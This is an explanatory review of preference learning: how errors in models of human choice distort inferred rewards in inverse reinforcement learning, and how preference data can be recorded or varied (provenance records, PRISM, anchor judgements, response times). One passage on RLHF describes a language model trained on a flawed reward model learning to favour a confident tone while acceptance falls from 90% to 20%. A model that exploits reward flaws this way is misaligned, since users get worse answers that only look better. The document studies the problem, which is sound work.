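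Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that the details of her work would reveal her goal, so a model that accounted for it would predict those details better. They agree this could happen, but warn that more realistic models don't always predict better. For years, programs that treated a sentence as just a string of words predicted the next word better than programs that represented its grammar.

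They also simulated a woman with nine days to finish a tedious paper. A rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, because waiting only delays the reward. She put it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treated her as rational apart from random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the model attributed her behaviour to randomness, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

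More data of the same kind can make the inference worse. Each extra day of waiting increased the first model's confidence in the wrong conclusion. The data that would help is often missing. Internet companies have short records of many people, and even their long records mainly cover what people do online. A company's records may show that a student read course notes every night for months, but not that she passed the exam and got a job.

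A flexible enough reward function can also hide an error in the choice model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who fail to notice some of their surroundings. If a driver crosses a patch of ice she didn't notice, a model that assumes perfect attention can explain her route by assigning a reward to driving on ice. That reward function may fit her route well, but a car that used it would seek out ice.

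In RLHF, the harm may appear only when a developer trains a language model on the inferred rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a weighted average of the true probability that people would accept an answer and some irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is a confident tone, with a weight of 0.6. A plain answer that 90% of people would accept scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36, while a confident answer that only 20% would accept scores 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68. This reward model could still predict votes well if confident answers in the training data were nearly always good. But a language model trained on it could learn to give the confident answer, and acceptance could fall from 90% to 20%.

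### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases can reveal what people want as well as hide it, provided that the analyst knows what the biases are.

Suppose three people prefer A to B by 1, 2 and 3 units. If they are perfectly rational, they all choose A every time, so their choices reveal only which option they prefer. If they choose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, they pick A 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, and an analyst can work out from these rates how strong each preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour contains no information about which of many reward functions a person has, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a related problem with people who are still learning. Knowing that they will eventually do about as well as possible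 needn't reveal how they rank the options they stop choosing.

Systematic biases can help in the same way. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver about to change lanes. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they valued speed. A short-sighted driver who valued speed highly tried to overtake by going off the road, while one who cared less about speed merged normally. An analyst who knew how far ahead the driver planned had to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had. The analyst typically gave the right one a probability of about 50% for the most short-sighted driver, but 25%, no better than guessing, for the one who planned furthest ahead.

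The researchers also tested a range of biases in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. With enough data, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which the reward function was easier to infer than it was from a perfectly rational chooser.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased people were merely noisy, their inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away, and an analyst who misses this will make the same mistake as the robot that misjudged the peanut shopper. Their inferences were often much better when they assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming none.

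All the people in these tests were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that testing the method on real people would require knowing their true reward functions, which researchers could learn only by making assumptions about those people's biases. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's problem again, and it limits how far experiments can show that one model of human bias recovers preferences better than another.

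### How much a small error costs

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that a small model error can cause a large error in the preferences in the worst case, but that the resulting error tends to stay small in more typical cases.

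Hong and colleagues proved that for any set of continuous observations, such as thermostat settings, some tiny error in the model of the chooser makes the inferred reward function badly wrong. To illustrate this worst case, suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20.37 degrees, and the analyst concludes that they like about that temperature. Suppose also that people who love the cold are a billion times more likely than the analyst assumes to stop within a trillionth of a degree of that setting. This quirk would affect fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, so the analyst's model of them is almost perfect. But it makes this particular reading far more probable if the person loves the cold.

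The proof designs the quirk around the very data that the analyst happened to collect, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to occur in practice. A thermostat that recorded only tenths of a degree couldn't even register the quirk. They therefore proved a second result, which excludes such cases:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × error in the choice model

The choice model's error is the average KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of difference, between its predictions and people's real choice probabilities. Halving this error also halves the limit on the squared error. The constant c must be above zero, which requires choice probabilities to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues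 found a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

In their tests on simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their movements worked, or were still learning the task, errors in the inferred rewards shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. The researchers also had ten real people play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad, so a program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained to imitate the players.

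This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and each improvement moved the model directly towards the players' real behaviour. An analyst who corrects one bias but misses another may not progress so steadily. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions don't hold could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

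### Which errors are tolerable

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate looked for guarantees that hold for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the three most common choice models are harmless, assuming unlimited data:

| What the analyst assumes | Errors that don't affect which behaviour comes out best | Errors that don't affect the ranking of all possible behaviour |
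|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| People are noisily rational, as in the formula with sensitivity β | Any, if people do everything occasionally and the best thing most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| People maximise reward and randomness together (maximum entropy) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

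Suppose someone's rewards for three routes are 3, 2 and 0, and they take the routes 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. The noisily rational model correctly ranks the first route best, but it ranks the second one last. This error is harmless if an analyst needs only the best route, but if roadworks close the first route, the model will favour the third over the second. By contrast, a wrong value of β only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

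The table applies when the analyst knows how much people discount the future and what their actions lead to. Skalse and Abate showed that an error about either can change which behaviour comes out best. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they then proved that even a small error can have a large effect, which they had not expected. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible behaviour identically. However small the error about discounting, they couldn't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

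For example, suppose a party gives someone 9 units of pleasure tonight and 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. If tomorrow counts for 90% as much as today, the party is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10, or zero, and they don't mind whether they go. They would also be indifferent to a party with 9,000 units of pleasure and 10,000 of tiredness. An analyst who knows how tired they would be, but thinks tomorrow counts for 91%, will infer 9.1 units of pleasure from the first party and 9,100 from the second. The second estimate is wrong by 100 units, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

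Errors about the outcomes of actions can have the same effect. A bet with an even chance of winning or losing 10,000 units is worth nothing on average, but an analyst who thinks the chance of winning is 51% would value it at 200 units.

Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in observing behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A to B by 0.001 units chooses A 50.025% of the time, and someone who prefers B by the same amount chooses A 49.975% of the time. Confusing the two hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent. But the person might care a great deal and be paying almost no attention, as in Xing's case, where reward and attention can't be separated.

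These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who found that errors about discounting had limited effects. They assumed that one reward function fits the data best and that choices respond smoothly to it. Skalse and Abate consider the first assumption false in most real cases and the second hard to interpret. They also object to measuring errors by the numerical difference between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cycling are very close, but the first favours the bicycle and the second the bus, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart and both favour the bicycle.

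However, guarantees that cover every possible reward function have to cover some very strange ones. If the analyst can assume that no party causes more than 100 units of tiredness, the same error about discounting changes the estimated pleasure by at most 1 unit. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function has to be within those limits, and the behaviour may not show whether it is.

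*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) brings these results together, extends them to wider classes of behaviour, and provides tools for testing new choice models. The problem matters most when the aim is to find out what people want. Skalse and Abate point out that it matters less when the aim is only for a machine to imitate people, because a wrong reward function may still produce the right behaviour.

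*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that has an imperfect model of its environment and infers rewards from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. The paper shows that, under some conditions, limited errors in the learner's beliefs about its surroundings add a limited amount to the error in the inferred rewards.

Observing people in different circumstances can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if the consequences of actions differ enough between the environments where people are observed, the inferred rewards can be reliable in new environments even if the data don't single out one reward function. Varied observations reduce the ambiguity that remains when the choice model is right, but they don't rule out a perverse Nadia, who would choose what she liked least in every environment.

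## What should be recorded or varied when preference data are collected?

Developers can make preference data easier to interpret by recording more about how each choice comes about, which saves information that already exists. They can also vary the conditions under which people choose, which is the only way to obtain judgements that people wouldn't otherwise have given.

| Problem | What a fuller record can do | What varying the conditions can do |
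|---|---|---|
| Raters worked under two different instructions | Show which instruction applied to each judgement | Show how the other instruction would have changed the same judgements |
| Experts write most of the technical prompts | Allow reweighting, if some ordinary users judged technical answers too | Remove the bias, even if nobody knows who the experts are |
| The longer answer is always the more accurate one | Reveal the problem | Solve it, by adding pairs where the shorter answer is more accurate |
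| A person might want the opposite of what they choose | Nothing | Nothing |

### A record of one comparison

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has a general format for provenance records called PROV. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) builds these records from three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a dataset. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or running program that bears some responsibility for what happened. In an example from the *PROV Model Primer* (W3C, 2013), a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart uses the chart's record to trace it back to a government dataset, a list of regions and the man who combined them.

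The format isn't specific to preferences, but it suits them well. An entry for one invented comparison might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Comparison 88213, from 14:02:10 to 14:03:25 |
| Agent | Rater 417, working for a labelling company on the developer's behalf |
| Entities used | A prompt about tenancy law, answer A (on the left) and answer B (on the right) |
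| Plan (PROV's term for instructions or a procedure) | Instructions, version 3: "Choose the more helpful answer" |
| Origin of the answers | A language model wrote both, and an editor then shortened B |
| Entity produced | The label "B is better" |

Each line could change how an analyst reads the label. For example, the editor's work suggests that the vote may be about length. The positions of the answers matter if raters favour one side, but the developer also has to vary them. Suppose B beats A 70% of the time when B is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The log odds are 0.85 and 0.41. If being on the left adds a fixed amount to B's log odds and being on the right subtracts the same amount, B's reward is higher than A's by the average, 0.63, and being on the left adds 0.22. If B had always appeared on the right, the analyst couldn't calculate either number, even with the positions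 recorded.

The entry doesn't show whether the rater read answer B to the end. Under W3C's definitions, something can be used in an activity without the result deriving from it. An artist may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas. The painting then doesn't derive from that paint, although the artist used it while working. Similarly, a label derives from an answer only if the answer influenced the choice, and a log of what was on the screen can't show whether it did.

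### Records of whole datasets

Many developers document a dataset as a whole instead. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It recommends that creators read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. The questions, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints, cover who collected the data and how much they were paid. *Data Cards* (2022) offers a similar template, whose provenance section distinguishes data from paid crowdsourcing, data from volunteers and artificially generated data.

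A datasheet takes much less work to produce than a record of every comparison. An analyst could learn from it that raters had worked under two different instructions, but not which instruction applied to a given comparison.

### PRISM's profiles of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records an unusual amount about the people who gave the ratings. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, each filled in a survey about their background, values and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to chatbots on topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each score to the participant's coded identity and profile.

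With the profiles, an analyst can see whose preferences a result reflects. In one simulation, 100 randomly chosen white participants from the US sample picked a single model for everybody. The average rating across the population seemed higher than when a representative 100 picked, but non-white participants were worse off, which an analyst with only the scores would have missed.

Kirk and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the US. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot.

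Such differences are harder to explain because participants chose their own topics. People in the US asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, so a model's rank in the US depends more on how it handles abortion. What people discussed also depended strongly on the instructions, in which Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in the open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

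Different topics can't fully explain the disagreement, because people still disagreed when their prompts were nearly identical. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants happened to ask whether God exists. But the researchers had to find such overlaps afterwards, and a collection designed to produce them could have yielded many more.

### Reconstructing reasons afterwards

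Records of behaviour usually leave out people's reasons for their decisions. Asking people to write down their reasons interrupts them, and they may defend a choice they never made, as in Wu's experiment with swapped answers. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to reconstruct the reasons later. Their program simulates a decision using a model based on human psychology. If the simulated choice matches the recorded one, they treat the simulation as an approximation of the person's reasoning.

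A simulated rater can pass the test by making the same choice as the real rater for a very different reason. Suppose rater 417 chose B because it was shorter. A simulation that judges only accuracy might also choose B, and would pass. With two options, even a simulation that tosses a coin passes half the time. Requiring a match on many choices would rule out some explanations, but not a simulation that has the opposite preferences and always picks the option it ranks lower.

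The reconstructed reason also comes partly from the choice, so an analyst who used it as further evidence of the rater's preference would be counting the choice twice. PROV can record the provenance of a provenance record, and a developer could use this feature to mark the reason as a program's guess.

### Random prompts and controlled changes

Assigning prompts at random ensures unconfoundedness, which an analyst would otherwise have to assume. It can also save money. In the earlier example about experts, 1,000 comparisons gave a corrected estimate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the company instead sent technical prompts to 200 randomly chosen users, the margin would be about 6.6 points, and the company wouldn't need to know who was an expert.

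The drawback is that people then judge answers to questions they would never ask. A user with no interest in tax law may have no preference between two answers about it. A reasonable compromise is to let people write their own prompts, then also assign a random sample of those prompts to other people.

When features of an answer usually occur together, changing one at a time makes it possible to estimate their rewards separately. In the earlier example, the developer could infer from the comparisons only that the rewards for length and accuracy add up to about 1. Suppose the developer pads some answers without changing their content, and the padded version wins against the original 60% of the time. The reward for length is then about 0.4, which leaves about 0.6 for accuracy.

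This assumes that the reward for length is the same whether or not an answer is accurate. If people like length only in accurate answers, the developer needs answers in all four combinations of long or short and accurate or inaccurate. Edits can also change more than the developer intended. For example, padding may make an answer sound less confident.

Holding a feature constant is easier than varying it but gives less information. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. The data therefore can't show whether people would have liked a 300-word answer. Even within the limit, longer answers tended to score higher.

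Repeating a comparison with the same rater tests that rater's consistency, while repeating it with several raters shows how far people agree.

### Adding a fixed standard

Comparisons between two answers can't show whether both are bad, and they give limited information about how much opinions of each answer vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by adding *anchors*, which are judgements of a single answer against a fixed standard.

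They assume that the value people place on an answer follows a bell curve with mean r and spread s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then:

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and every spread, leaves all these probabilities unchanged. So comparisons alone can't identify the level or the scale, however many are collected.

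Now suppose raters also say whether each answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let those two standards be τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of raters who think the answer meets them. Converting each share to its position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, gives two equations with two unknowns. Their solution is:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

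If τ₁ is 0 and τ₂ is 1, an answer that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has a z₁ of 1 and a z₂ of 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. An answer that 69% call acceptable and 50% call good also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2. Raters comparing the two answers directly would choose each equally often, so the comparison wouldn't show that the second divides people more.

The result holds only if all raters mean the same thing by "acceptable". If some raters are stricter than others, the formula will treat their different standards as different opinions of the answer.

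Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. With one dataset, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picked the better answer in 71.7% of cases on a standard benchmark, and a model with anchors did so in 80.4%. On a second benchmark, the anchored model did slightly worse, with 58.2% against the ordinary model's 59.3%. Halving the number of anchors made little difference.

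The anchors in these tests came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned about good answers. The tests also don't show how well the method would work with human judgements of "acceptable" and "good".

### How long people take and where they look

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and a website can time them at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when it reaches a limit on either side. With the limits at 1 and −1, the model implies that:

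reward difference = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

The log odds in this version are twice the reward difference. The model predicts the following, with times given relative to the average for a tie:

| Reward difference | Share choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.987 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

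Response times are most useful for strong preferences. When the difference in value between two options rises from 2 to 4, people's choices hardly change, but their response times halve. For weak preferences, choices are much more informative than times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found the same pattern, and using response times reduced errors in its simulations based on three sets of real choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model adapting to new people only from examples of their choices will fail for some reward functions, and that adding response times can fix this. All of these results depend on people deciding roughly as the psychological model describes.

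Xing measured how informative response times are in an experiment where the right answer was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice itself. That is much more, but still very little, because identifying which of the four possible sizes was present takes up to 2 bits.

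The experimenters also tracked people's eye movements. Each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 71%. This is evidence about which option people choose, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. People may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

Judging bars is a perceptual task, but comparing two 300-word answers requires a couple of minutes of reading, which could easily hide a difference of 0.8 seconds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times as a sign of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers with judgements from 227 crowdworkers. It compared times only within each rater's own work, because a slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one.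 In simulations, this approach needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model, but on MultiPref the times were no use as a sign of preference strength.

Using the level of agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised accuracy on a benchmark by 3 percentage points. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight gave a 0.6-point improvement, which could be chance.

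Xing hopes that response times will separate near-ties from large differences that raters fail to notice, but the running-total model gives some reason for doubt. In that model, the total drifts at the same speed for a difference of 2 that gets 5% of a rater's attention as for a difference of 0.1 that gets all of it, so both cases produce the same pattern of response times and choices. Very fast answers could still identify raters who skim. For the medicine answers with different doses, a better test would be to highlight the doses for a random half of the raters and see whether this changes their votes.

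### Money, privacy and being watched

Some of these measures cost very little, because a developer's software already has the prompt, the answers, their order and the time, and only needs to save them. People's time is more expensive. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 for all 1,500, or 23p for each of the 68,371 scored answers, excluding the cost of recruiting participants and running the models. If four people judge every pair instead of one, a fixed budget covers only about a quarter as many pairs.

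Detailed profiles also put raters' privacy at risk. Five age bands, three genders, 30 countries and eight religions make 3,600 combinations, more than twice the number of people in PRISM, so many profiles would fit only one person. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone. They acknowledge that risks remain, especially because some conversations are about sensitive subjects. Broader categories would protect people better but make it harder to adjust for who the raters were.

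Finally, recording can change the behaviour it is meant to capture. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers behind their sliders so that one score wouldn't influence the next. But before the conversations began, they asked people how much they valued things like factual accuracy, which may have made people pay more attention to accuracy when they scored the answers. In MultiPref, raters had to explain their choices and answer other questions, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these extra tasks made the response times uninformative.

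Raters who know they are being timed may slow down to look careful or speed up to look competent. Timing them secretly would avoid this but deny them a say in what the developer collects. A developer could instead get everyone's consent to timing and show a clock to only a random half. If the two halves vote differently, the clock is affecting their choices. Even if they vote alike, knowing about the timing may have changed how both halves behave.
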